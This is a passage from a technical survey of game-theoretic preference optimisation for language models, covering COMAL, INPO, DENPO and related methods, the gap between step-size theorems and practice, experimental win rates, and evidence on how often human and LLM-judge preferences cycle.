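Here μ is a known increasing function, such as the logistic function, and Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θ_ij = −Θ_ji. Θ_ij measures the advantage of feature i over feature j, so preferences between features can form a cycle. The three-response game fits the model exactly when each response has its own feature, Θ holds the margins, and μ(z) = ½ + z.

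The main result covers a procedure that estimates Θ and then uses the equilibrium of the regularised game for that estimate as the policy. If E is the error in the estimate, the policy's gap in the true regularised game is at most a constant times the average of |Eφ(y)|² over its responses. With the logistic function, a KL penalty and τ = 0.1, the constant is 1.5. If |Eφ(y)| is typically 0.1, the gap is therefore at most 0.015, compared with 0.026 from the bound that doesn't use the penalty.

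The error is squared in the bound because the game is symmetric. An error in Θ cancels when the policy plays against itself, so it matters only to the extent that the best opponent differs from the policy. The penalty keeps that difference below a multiple of √gap. The gap is therefore at most a multiple of error × √gap, and dividing by √gap and then squaring both sides gives the bound. The argument works for any penalty that is curved enough, including alternatives to KL like those *RSPO* uses.

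Lee and colleagues turn this into two learning algorithms. Greedy sampling refits Θ after every comparison and lets the resulting equilibrium policy choose the next pair. Its total gap after T comparisons is of the order of the smaller of

d⁴(log T)²/(τ C_min) and d²√(T/C_min),

up to further logarithmic factors. C_min measures how well the available responses cover all directions of the feature space. The other algorithm explores first, then fixes its estimate and stops learning. Its bounds grow faster with T but have no explicit factor of d, which helps when there are many features and Θ has a low rank.

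With ten features, τ = 0.1 and equal hidden constants, the logarithmic bound is tighter than the square-root bound only after about 500 billion comparisons, or later if coverage is poor. Nan and colleagues list this result among those that still depend exponentially on 1/τ under a KL penalty. The stated bound contains no such factor, but it assumes good coverage from the start, and their worst case is hard because coverage is missing.

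### Step sizes in theory and in practice

The inner-loop theorem behind COMAL limits the step size η to τ/(τ² + 0.5). The language-model runs began with 1/η = 0.002 and ητ = 1/3, so η was 500 and τ was 1/1500. For that τ the limit is about 0.0013, so the initial η was about 375,000 times the limit.

The step size η really was 500, so a change of notation doesn't explain the large discrepancy. Liu and colleagues use the same η in the proximal step and in the INPO loss, and they define η⁻¹ as the strength of the KL penalty in that loss. The loss sets a target of η/2 for the difference between the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities, measured from the anchors. If 0.002 were η rather than η⁻¹, this target would be 0.001, training would change almost nothing, and τ would be 167.

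The theorem is cautious, but not by that much. Near the equilibrium of a game with three responses in a circle, one inner step multiplies the distance by about

√((1 − ητ)² + η²ω²), with ω² = m₁m₂m₃/(m₁ + m₂ + m₃),

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the margins. With ητ = 1/3, the distance shrinks only if ηω is below 0.745. The three-response game has ω = 0.21, so η can be at most about 3.6. Even the weak circle in the 60/40 mixture of rater groups limits η to about 70.

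With η = 500 and exact steps, the inner loop never settles in the three-response game. The first step moves almost all probability to c. The probability then stays on a for two steps, b for two and c for two, and this cycle repeats. After six inner steps, when COMAL would replace the reference policy, the policy nearly always answers c, and response a beats it 80% of the time.

Real networks don't behave like this because they never complete the step. The target difference is 250, but each iteration makes only about 313 gradient updates with a learning rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. While the actual difference D stays far below 250, the gradient of (D − 250)² pushes the winner up and the loser down with nearly constant force. The anchors affect this force only through D, and a D of 10 weakens it by 4%. The losses of iterative IPO, INPO and COMAL are therefore almost the same here, and the length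 of training sets the effective step size. This makes it hard to attribute differences between these methods to their theorems.

Liu and colleagues strengthened the penalties for Llama-3 after the first round, raising 1/η to 0.1. This makes the target difference 5, which a network can reach, so the anchors have a real effect. At η = 10, the step size is still about 150 times the theorem's limit for τ = 1/30, but only three times the limit in the three-response game. The change restored stability, which is consistent with the analysis but doesn't confirm it, since Qwen2.5 stayed stable with 1/η at 0.002 throughout.

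Following the theorem at the original τ is impractical. Each step would remove less than a millionth of the divergence, so a hundredfold reduction would take about ten million iterations. At 5.6 hours each, that is more than 6,000 years on the same eight cards. With τ = 1, twelve steps are enough, so 18 iterations would cover one and a half outer rounds. But in the three-response game, an exact round at τ = 1 removes only about 4% of the divergence from the Nash policy.

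Nan and colleagues' experiments show the same mismatch. Their theorem sets η to 2τ/(1 + 4τ²), which is 0.005 for the largest τ they tried, but the runs with that τ used η = 133. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that the losses for a neural network can be highly non-convex, and no known algorithm provably minimises them efficiently. Even a run with the prescribed step size would therefore have no proof that each step reaches its target.

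## Results on language models

No convergence theorem covers the published training runs on language models, because their step sizes are far outside the range the theorems allow. Whether these methods produce better models therefore has to be tested by experiment. The results depend partly on which oracle supplies the preferences during training and on which judge evaluates the finished models. A judge is independent if it played no part in the training.

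### COMAL on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5

Liu and colleagues tested COMAL on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on example answers. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 instructions, which they split into six parts. Each training iteration used one part, so the 18 iterations passed through the collection three times, and they updated the reference policy after every pass. The oracle was an equal mixture of two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. The same oracle compared the finished models' answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval.

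The baselines were the base model, single fits of DPO and IPO, iterative IPO (plain self-play) and INPO (a fixed reference policy). On Llama, iterative IPO and INPO with a weak penalty (1/η = 0.002) deteriorated quickly from the seventh iteration, so the comparison uses their best versions, from the sixth. Two further versions with a strong penalty (1/η = 0.1) stayed stable for all 18 iterations. Each entry below is the percentage of prompts on which the column's model beat the row's opponent.

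| Opponent | COMAL, Llama | Iterative IPO, Llama | COMAL, Qwen | Iterative IPO, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90.43 | 94.16 | 90.68 | 91.68 |
| IPO, one fit | 78.39 | 79.25 | 78.63 | 77.02 |
| DPO, one fit | 78.63 | 78.63 | 79.50 | 76.65 |
| INPO | 64.22 | 53.79 | 57.89 | 50.43 |
| Iterative IPO | 60.25 | – | 56.89 | – |
| INPO, strong penalty | 86.09 | 89.19 | – | – |
| Iterative IPO, strong penalty | 62.98 | 50.68 | – | – |

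COMAL beat every opponent on both models. On Llama, it also won 80.5% of comparisons against SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. But its advantage over iterative IPO on Llama comes entirely from the strong opponents, since iterative IPO did as well or better against the four weakest.

There are enough prompts to support the main result. All the percentages are multiples of 1/805, so each prompt counted as one win or one loss. This gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for a win rate near 60%. COMAL's lead over iterative IPO is about six standard errors on Llama and four on Qwen. These errors do not include variation between training runs, which cannot be estimated from the published win rates. When Nan and colleagues later trained each of their models three times, most benchmark win rates had a standard deviation between 0.4 and 3 points.

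### Unequal schedules on Llama

On Llama, COMAL was the only method that changed its penalty during training. It used 1/η = 0.002 for the first six iterations and 0.1 for the other twelve. INPO used the same settings and reference policy for its first six iterations, so its best model is close to COMAL's model after a third of its training. The 64.22% result therefore mostly measures how much COMAL's other twelve iterations added.

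Those twelve iterations used a new reference policy and a penalty fifty times stronger. Separating the effects of the two changes would require continuing INPO and iterative IPO from their best models with 1/η = 0.1. Liu and colleagues argue that a looser constraint cannot explain COMAL's advantage, because iterative IPO is even less constrained and still performs worse. However, the change of penalty could still explain it.

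The Qwen experiment is cleaner because every algorithm kept 1/η at 0.002. Checkpoint selection favoured the baselines, since iterative IPO and INPO were evaluated at their best checkpoint and COMAL at its last. COMAL's lead was smaller here, with a win rate of about 57% to 58% against each.

Even this result is hard to attribute to the moving reference policy. At 1/η = 0.002, the target difference is so far away that the losses of all three methods push the network in almost the same way. The near-tie between iterative IPO and INPO, at 50.43%, fits this. But COMAL's design lies between the other two, because INPO's reference policy never moves, COMAL's moves every six iterations, and iterative IPO measures each step only from the latest policy. It is therefore unclear why COMAL beats both by a similar amount. Chance variation between runs may have contributed.

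### An oracle without cycles

Liu and colleagues chose a mixture of two reward models to simulate disagreement among annotators. Such mixtures can produce circular preferences, as the 60/40 split between two groups of raters showed. An equal mixture cannot. Two lines of algebra, which are not part of the paper's argument, prove this. Write d₁ and d₂ for the amounts by which the two reward models score y above y′. Then

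P(y ≻ y′) > ½ exactly when σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) > 1, that is, when σ(d₁) > 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂).

Since σ is increasing, this means d₁ > −d₂, or r₁(y) + r₂(y) > r₁(y′) + r₂(y′).

The oracle therefore prefers whichever answer has the higher sum of rewards. Each answer has a single sum, so the answers to a prompt can always be ranked, and the preferences in the main experiment contain no cycles. If one reward model's scores vary much more than the other's, the ranking mostly follows that model.

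The preferences are still not Bradley-Terry, because no single reward reproduces the exact probabilities of the mixture. But on every prompt, the answer with the highest r₁ + r₂ is a Condorcet winner (ties aside), so the Nash policy always gives it. Ordinary RLHF with r₁ + r₂ as the reward and a vanishing penalty would end at the same policy. This baseline would have shown whether the game formulation adds anything here.

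The deduction also changes how to interpret the failure of iterative IPO on Llama. In the three-response game, plain self-play spirals outward because the preferences are circular. When there is a Condorcet winner and the steps are small enough, the last policy of self-play converges to that winner. The collapse after six iterations is therefore not evidence of the spiral that COMAL prevents. Liu and colleagues suspect it happened because Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been extensively fine-tuned and was easy to damage. Large steps are another possible cause.

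Whole models could still beat each other in a circle, because the ranking of models can differ from prompt to prompt, but the published results show no such circle. Among the five Llama models with a full set of results, the order from strongest to weakest is COMAL, iterative IPO, INPO, DPO and IPO, and each model beats all those below it.

### Eight defeated rivals and the best opponent

A Nash policy must win at least half of its comparisons against any opponent, but COMAL was tested against eight opponents on Llama and five on Qwen. Each was either the base model or a version of it fine-tuned on the same prompts with the same oracle. Beating these opponents does not give an upper bound on COMAL's exploitability gap, because the gap depends on the best possible opponent.

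It is easy to build a strong opponent from COMAL itself by drawing four answers to each prompt from COMAL's policy and keeping the one with the highest sum of rewards. The oracle then compares this answer with a single new draw from COMAL. If answers rarely tie, the single draw is the best of the five one time in five, so the oracle prefers the opponent's answer on 80% of prompts. The opponent's average win probability would be lower, since the oracle is unsure when two answers have similar rewards. The test would need only extra samples and oracle calls, and it would give a lower bound on the gap for every method in the table.

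COMAL's results against the base model also suggest that it is some way from the Nash policy. On Llama, its win rate against the base model is 90.43%, the lowest of the five fine-tuned models with full results; the highest is 94.16%. On Qwen it ties with DPO for the lowest, although the differences there are within the noise. Under a Bradley-Terry model, iterative IPO's 94% against the base on Llama and COMAL's 60% against iterative IPO would imply about 96% for COMAL against the base.

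In general, a Nash policy can do worse than other policies against a weak opponent, but that is a weaker excuse here. If a prompt counts as a win whenever the oracle prefers the policy's answer, the Nash policy would win every prompt on which the base model gave a worse answer and would never lose a prompt, whereas COMAL lost almost 10% of the prompts.

### Scores on standard benchmarks

Liu and colleagues also ran six public benchmarks. GSM8K tests school mathematics, MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on many subjects, BBH contains reasoning puzzles, and HumanEval contains programming tasks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use GPT-4 as the judge, so they are the only independent comparison of answer quality in this experiment.

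| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 77.0 | 63.5 | 66.4 | 79.2 | 25.0 | 21.3 |
| DPO | 73.5 | 62.7 | 51.0 | 65.6 | 48.6 | 33.0 |
| Iterative IPO | 71.5 | 64.4 | 62.6 | 77.7 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| INPO | 73.0 | 64.7 | 61.7 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 41.0 |
| COMAL | 77.5 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen base | 77.5 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 84.0 | 14.7 | 22.3 |
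| DPO | 91.0 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 86.6 | 34.8 | 54.3 |
| Iterative IPO | 91.0 | 70.8 | 71.9 | 86.3 | 42.9 | 64.5 |
| INPO | 91.5 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 86.8 | 39.8 | 62.2 |
| COMAL | 91.0 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 85.1 | 42.2 | 63.0 |

COMAL's advantage over iterative IPO disappears when GPT-4 is the judge. COMAL scores higher on AlpacaEval with Llama, and iterative IPO scores higher in the other three comparisons. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, so each score has a standard error of about two points, and none of the four differences is decisive.

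Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for COMAL's result on Arena-Hard. They evaluated iterative IPO at its best checkpoint but COMAL at its last, and Arena-Hard compares every model with one fixed baseline, which COMAL does not optimise for. The second explanation applies equally to AlpacaEval, where they count COMAL's score in its favour. GPT-4 was not used to compare COMAL's answers directly with those of iterative IPO, so it is unclear how much of the 60% win rate depends on the two reward models.

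The benchmarks ease the worry that a moving reference policy lets a model drift and lose its abilities. On Llama, COMAL lost about three points on BBH and two on HumanEval, while a single DPO fit lost about 15 and 14. Iterative IPO and INPO kept these abilities about as well as COMAL, so the moving reference policy in particular does not explain the smaller losses. The other reason to keep a trusted reference policy is to prevent harmful answers, which none of the six benchmarks measures.

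### A smaller run with a pairwise oracle

Liu and colleagues first published COMAL in October 2024 with a different language-model experiment, which the later version keeps in an appendix. They fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations, or seven passes through UltraFeedback. Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B was the oracle and also judged the finished models. It reads two answers together and picks one, so it can express cyclic preferences, although the results do not show whether it did.

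| Opponent | COMAL's win rate, best checkpoints | COMAL's win rate, final checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.53 | 74.53 |
| DPO, one fit | 70.56 | 67.83 |
| IPO, one fit | 68.82 | 65.09 |
| Iterative IPO | 55.90 | 54.53 |
| INPO, 1/η = 0.01 | 55.16 | 58.39 |
| INPO, 1/η = 0.002 | 51.30 | 56.77 |

At their best checkpoints, COMAL leads the INPO run with the weaker penalty by 1.3 points, less than one standard error. So COMAL and INPO are practically tied at their best in the only COMAL experiment on a language model where preferences could be circular. The difference is clearer at the end of training, because both INPO runs got worse after the fifth pass while COMAL kept improving until the sixth.

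The schedule again favoured COMAL. COMAL followed the same path as the weaker-penalty INPO for the first two passes. Liu and colleagues moved its reference policy at the start of the third pass because they had seen INPO hardly improve between its second and fourth passes, and they also raised 1/η to 0.01. A developer without that INPO run would have to guess when to move the reference policy.

Iterative IPO improved fastest at first, but it fell behind after the first pass while its answers grew rapidly longer. This growth is a reason for caution with any automatic judge, since many prefer long answers.

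### Tests of the other methods

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD, the earliest of these methods for language models, on text summarisation. The same preference model supplied the training signal and judged the results, and Liu and colleagues cite this as the precedent for their own evaluation. This setup shows whether an algorithm optimises the preference model it is given, without mixing in disagreements between that model and a separate judge, but it cannot show whether people would prefer the resulting answers.

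According to Liu and colleagues, Wang, Ma and colleagues compared Magnetic Preference Optimization only with reward-based methods such as PPO and DPO. They reported win rates against the base model but no scores on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. A win rate against the base model is weak evidence of closeness to equilibrium. For example, in the Llama experiment, iterative IPO beat the base model more often than COMAL did but lost to COMAL.

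In the test of Nash Prox, a pairwise judge built on the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 supplied the preferences for training Google's Gemma-3-4B. A separate, much larger model, Gemma-3-27B, compared the results on held-out prompts. Nash Prox beat the starting model, online DPO and online IPO. Its main difference from online IPO is the second penalty, which pulls the model towards a slowly moving copy of itself, so the result supports that penalty in particular.

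Zhou and colleagues evaluated EGPO by pairwise win rates under the same preference model that they treated as the truth in training. Zhang and colleagues reported that their optimistic method, ONPO, outscored earlier methods on public benchmarks. Liu and colleagues describe these studies and their own as extensive evidence that algorithms with provable last-iterate convergence are effective for language models, but the studies show only good scores after a few rounds, with step sizes that the theorems do not allow. The theorem for ONPO also covers only the average policy.

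The next table compares the designs, including two experiments from 2026 and the earlier test of SPPO. DENPO is the practical version of ENPO, which uses a separate explorer policy, and Diff.-NPO adapts the regularised game to diffusion models.

| Method | Trained model | Training oracle | Can the oracle express cycles? | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B | PairRM, pairwise | yes | GPT-4 Turbo |
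| COMAL, small run | Qwen2-1.5B | OffsetBias, pairwise | yes | same oracle |
| COMAL, main run | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | equal mixture of two reward models | no | same oracle; GPT-4 on two benchmarks |
| Nash Prox | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | yes | Gemma-3-27B |
| DENPO | Llama-3-8B | one reward model | no | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo |
| Diff.-NPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | average rank from five scorers | no | the same five scorers |

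Only SPPO and Nash Prox use both an oracle that can express cycles and an independent judge. None of the experiments trains a new opponent to beat the finished model, which would be the most direct test of exploitability.

### INPO and DENPO at different step sizes

Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations, using 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts in each. They compared DENPO with INPO and with XPO, an exploration method designed for Bradley-Terry preferences. They ran each configuration three times and used independent judges, which makes this the most careful evaluation of the group. The table gives average win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length and judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and on Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o mini.

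| 1/η | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| 0.00375 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| 0.001875 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| 0.0009375 | 26.8 | 47.9 | 17.7 | 55.1 |

The base model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.4% on Arena-Hard, and XPO scored 40.8% and 45.3%. INPO gave a large improvement at its default step size, and DENPO was no better at that step size. With larger steps (a smaller 1/η), INPO got steadily worse until it fell below the base model, while DENPO improved.

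With each method at its best step size, DENPO leads by 4.3 points on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2, it leads by 2.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 4.6 with GPT-4o mini. Based on the spread between the three runs, the AlpacaEval 2 lead is only a little over two standard errors under GPT-4 Turbo, but more than seven under GPT-4o mini. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions scored out of ten, the two methods score almost the same, at 7.04 and 6.99.

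The range of step sizes limits the comparison. INPO did best with the smallest step in the range and DENPO with the largest on three of the four measures, so either might do better with a step size outside that range. The default setting also gives the reference policy a third of the weight in each update, while the other three settings give it two thirds, so the step size is not the only difference between the settings in the table.

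The budgets also differ. DENPO scored higher after two iterations than the best INPO did after three, using 320,000 generated answers to INPO's 480,000. But DENPO also trains its explorer, so it took about 32 GPU-hours, compared with 22 for INPO.

Nan and colleagues credit both the explorer and the term that rewards the new policy for keeping its own recent answers likely. That term probably matters a great deal at large step sizes. INPO's loss, like REBEL's, lets both answers in a pair become less probable, and the term counteracts this.

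None of these gains comes from handling cyclic preferences. A single reward model supplied the training feedback, so the answers to each prompt always formed a ranking. XPO was designed for this setting, yet INPO beat it, perhaps partly because the two methods sample answers differently.

### Diffusion models

Hu and colleagues trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between images. The current model generated eight images for each prompt. Five automatic scorers ranked them, and the images with the best and worst average rank became the training pair. The scorers estimate human preference, the match between image and text, or visual appeal.

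The same five scorers judged the finished models. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each model beat its original version, averaged over the scorers. Online DPO, the baseline, uses the same kind of training pairs but is anchored only to the fixed reference policy.

| Test prompts | Online DPO, SD 1.5 | Diff.-NPO, SD 1.5 | Online DPO, SDXL | Diff.-NPO, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
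| Pick-a-Pic | 74.8 | 78.5 | 74.2 | 77.7 |
| Parti-Prompts | 71.1 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| HPSv2 | 75.8 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 77.3 |

Diff.-NPO has the highest average win rate in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5 points. On SDXL, however, online DPO has a higher win rate on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, for all three sets of prompts. On Parti-Prompts, Diff.-NPO's images beat the original model's on CLIP only 45.8% of the time. All these win rates are against one fixed, weak opponent, so they provide little evidence about the equilibrium of the game.

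Average ranks also remove the cycles that the method should be able to handle. Suppose two scorers rank three images A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Three of the five prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, and three prefer C to A, which is a cycle. But the average ranks are 2.0 for A, 1.8 for B and 2.2 for C, so the training pair is B over C and the data don't contain the cycle. A general preference oracle could instead have used the share of scorers that prefer one image to the other.

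A further experiment varied how the update divides its weight between the fixed reference policy and the previous policy. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward score was 0.69 with all the weight on the reference policy, 0.89 with half, 0.78 with a third (the share that INPO and COMAL use) and 0.81 with a ninth. The results favour using both policies, but the uneven pattern suggests that the differences between the intermediate settings are partly noise.

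In the other experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced their logistic loss with INPO's squared loss, and win rates dropped substantially. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, for example, the CLIP win rate fell from 60.3% to 54.8%. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the loss and the training pairs. The squared loss assumes that the winner of a pair is drawn at random with the oracle's probability, but in practice the image with the better average rank always wins. The INPO and COMAL runs on language models have the same mismatch.

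## How often preferences cycle, and whether the Nash policy is the right goal

The experiments on language models do not show that handling circular preferences produced any of the gains. If real preferences rarely cycle, the game and its loops use a lot of extra computation to reach roughly what a reward model would give. Even if preferences do cycle, whether developers should want the Nash policy is a separate question.

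### Cycles within one person

In the classic experiment, reported in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students (27%) chose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each time picking the partner who was better on two of the three qualities.

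The group's majorities formed the same cycle, by 39 to 23, 57 to 5 and 33 to 29, but only because of the 17 students whose own preferences were cyclic. Without them, the first partner loses to the second by 22 to 23, so the majorities no longer form a cycle.

The totals alone also show that some individual students' choices cycled. A student with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if all 62 students were consistent, the three majorities would add up to at most 124 votes. They add up to 129, so at least five students must have made cyclic choices.

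The same test applies to the three-response game, whose win rates of 90%, 90% and 80% add up to 2.6. The sum cannot exceed 2 for a population of people with consistent rankings or for a mixture of Bradley-Terry raters, so at least 60% of the raters would need to have cyclic preferences themselves. The game is a fair stress test for algorithms, but its cycle is stronger than any that pooling consistent raters can produce among three responses.

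Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) used five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning it rose from 7/24 to 11/24. A person may choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, whose chances look almost the same, but the better chance between the two extremes. Tversky picked eight of 18 volunteers after a trial session and had them compare every pair 20 times. He reported that some of them violated transitivity systematically. Because he selected the participants and designed the gambles to produce such violations, the result does not measure how common they are.

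According to Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Tversky's conclusion that individual preferences can be intransitive stayed controversial because his statistics did not allow each participant to have a different true ranking. *Transitivity of preferences* re-examines his data and those of more than 20 other studies, and concludes that unambiguous evidence of individual intransitivity is lacking. If a person's ranking changes from one occasion to the next, their pooled choices can cycle, as a group's can, even though each ranking is consistent.

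*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018), however, found cycles in choices among three lotteries, where the first will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. (Three-sided dice numbered 2-4-9, 1-6-8 and 3-5-7 have this property, each beating the next five times in nine.) Even after allowing for noisy but transitive choice, the study found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. So people's preferences probably can cycle when the options encourage it. None of these experiments measures how often preferences cycle over ordinary answers to ordinary prompts.

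### Cycles from pooling people

Pooling the preferences of people who are each consistent can produce a cycle. In the simplest case, three equal groups rank three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) asks how likely this is. It uses a looser standard than Bradley-Terry, under which a reward captures a set of preferences if the response that the majority prefers always has the higher reward, whatever the exact win rate. Without ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no majority cycle. Checking triples is enough, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. Either the third response beats the first,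 which makes a cycle of three, or the first beats the third, so dropping the second leaves a shorter cycle to which the same argument applies.

With three responses, cycles are uncommon. Liu, Long and colleagues drew random splits of a population among the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the splits produced a cycle. The chance rises quickly with more responses. If three raters each pick a ranking at random, their majority preferences over any given three responses form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases. Thirty responses can be divided into ten non-overlapping triples, which are independent, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 responses, it is above 99%.

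This result extends to the Luce model, in which a rater builds a ranking from the top down, picking each response with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance of a cycle still approaches one exponentially as responses are added.

I think this theorem supports only a narrow claim about majority votes in small panels. Under the Luce model, a rater ranks a response with weight w above one with weight w′ with probability w/(w + w′), which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with reward log w. A reward therefore represents the population's preferences perfectly, and they have no cycles. The theorem's cycles come from taking the majority of a small panel, and for a fixed set of responses with different weights they disappear as the panel grows. The preference game uses the probability that a random person prefers one response to another, so the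 theorem gives no reason to expect cycles in it.

The same caution applies to the second result, that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three raters, the probability that one exists among n responses falls as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and with larger panels the rate approaches 1/n. Even a response with 100 times the weight of every other would lose the three-rater vote to about one rival in 3,400, and a language model can produce far more than 3,400 responses.

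The Nash policy randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, and Liu, Long and colleagues add that it then mixes at least three responses if there are no ties. The responses fall into tiers, with everything in a higher tier beating everything in a lower one, and the Nash policy uses only the top tier. A cycle therefore affects the policy only if it is in the top tier. In one example from Liu, Long and colleagues, three responses beat each other in a circle and a fourth beats all three, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth.

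Reward maximisation and the Nash policy can select different responses even when preferences don't cycle. Suppose that two of five raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other three rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. A has the best average rank and gets the highest fitted reward. The Nash policy gives C, which two raters put last, while reward maximisation gives A, which all five put first or second. It is not obvious that C is the better choice.

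### Cycles in language-model judges

Most training runs use a model as the preference oracle, so cycles in the model's preferences matter more directly than cycles in people's. The next table compares three measured cycle rates with the rate that coin flips without ties would produce.

| Study | Judge | What could cycle | Observed rate | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | three models' answers to one instruction | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
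| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | the same | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | four models, judging coherence | three summaries of one document | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and others | four answers to one prompt | 5–9% | 62.5% |

The first two rows come from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), which showed the judges each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo cycled most when the three models it compared were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to what random guessing would give, so its cycles are weak evidence about preferences. Averaged over all instructions, the results showed no cycles between whole models.

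Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, instead stress that between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. But each document had eight summaries and so 56 triples. If each triple had a 1% chance of cycling, independently of the others, 43% of documents would contain a cycle.

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat cycles as random error. Before computing rewards for GRPO, they discard the comparisons that contradict the best overall ranking. With Qwen3-14B this gave the best average rank over seven benchmark scores, although several of the differences are within the error bars. Gupta and Kumar tried a similar repair, but it did not bring their rankings closer to human judgements.

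Other measurements suggest that noise does not fully explain the cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, simulated judges that follow the Bradley-Terry model and found that circular triples became rarer as they added candidates. When real language models ranked homeless households and emergency patients by urgency, the share of circular triples levelled off instead.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the single-score explanation. Seven open language models compared 50 items on each of four tasks, with four prompt wordings and both item orders. The violations of strong stochastic transitivity were too large for any statistical model with one score per item and independent noise. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted held-out choices better, but in 8 of the 28 combinations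 of model and task, the fit needed only one ranking. Some of the largest mixtures appeared when models compared the half-lives of isotopes. That task has a right answer, so the extra rankings there probably reflect ignorance more than competing values.

Combining rankings by different criteria can produce cycles, as can combining rankings by different people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked language models by several performance metrics and found a cycle in 51 of 57 subjects of the MMLU test. However, it tried every set of three from six metrics, including running time and output length, and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle.

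Cycles occur in a few per cent of comparisons by good judges, mostly between answers of similar quality. No study here measures how often they occur among the best answers, which matter most because a trained policy would choose between them.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

A preference need not be wholly circular or wholly transitive. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, write the log-odds that y beats y′ as

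r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′).

The first part is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward. The second is purely cyclic, meaning its average over all opponents is zero for every response.

In the three-response game, the log-odds are 2.20 for b over a, 2.20 for c over b and 1.39 for a over c. Each response's reward is its average log-odds against all three responses, including itself, which gives −0.27 for a, 0 for b and 0.27 for c. Subtracting the differences in reward from the log-odds leaves 1.93 for each of the three comparisons, so the preferences in this game are mostly cyclic.

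*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that a cyclic part does not always produce a cycle. In the 50/50 mixture of two rater groups from the beginning, the reward gap between neighbours is about 0.17 and the cyclic part is about 0.13. A leads C by two reward gaps, or about 0.34, which is larger than the cyclic part, so A still beats C and there is no cycle.

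An earlier general preference model gave each response a vector and computed the log-odds from the two vectors, using the same kind of bilinear formula that Lee and colleagues analysed. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed vector length, there is some cycle for which this model cannot also represent a response that beats every member. This limitation matters because the Nash policy is simple when one response beats all the others, even if the others form a cycle. Adding the scalar reward removes the limitation, and the model still needs only one pass per response.

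Their training method starts with the reward part and brings in the cyclic part gradually. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combined model beat both models it combines by 1.23 percentage points when built on a two-billion-parameter Gemma, and policies trained with it also scored higher. These gains do not show that human preferences cycle, since a more flexible model can fit better for other reasons. The cyclic test data in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), the paper on the earlier model, do not show it either, because the researchers built those cycles by linking comparisons on different criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness.

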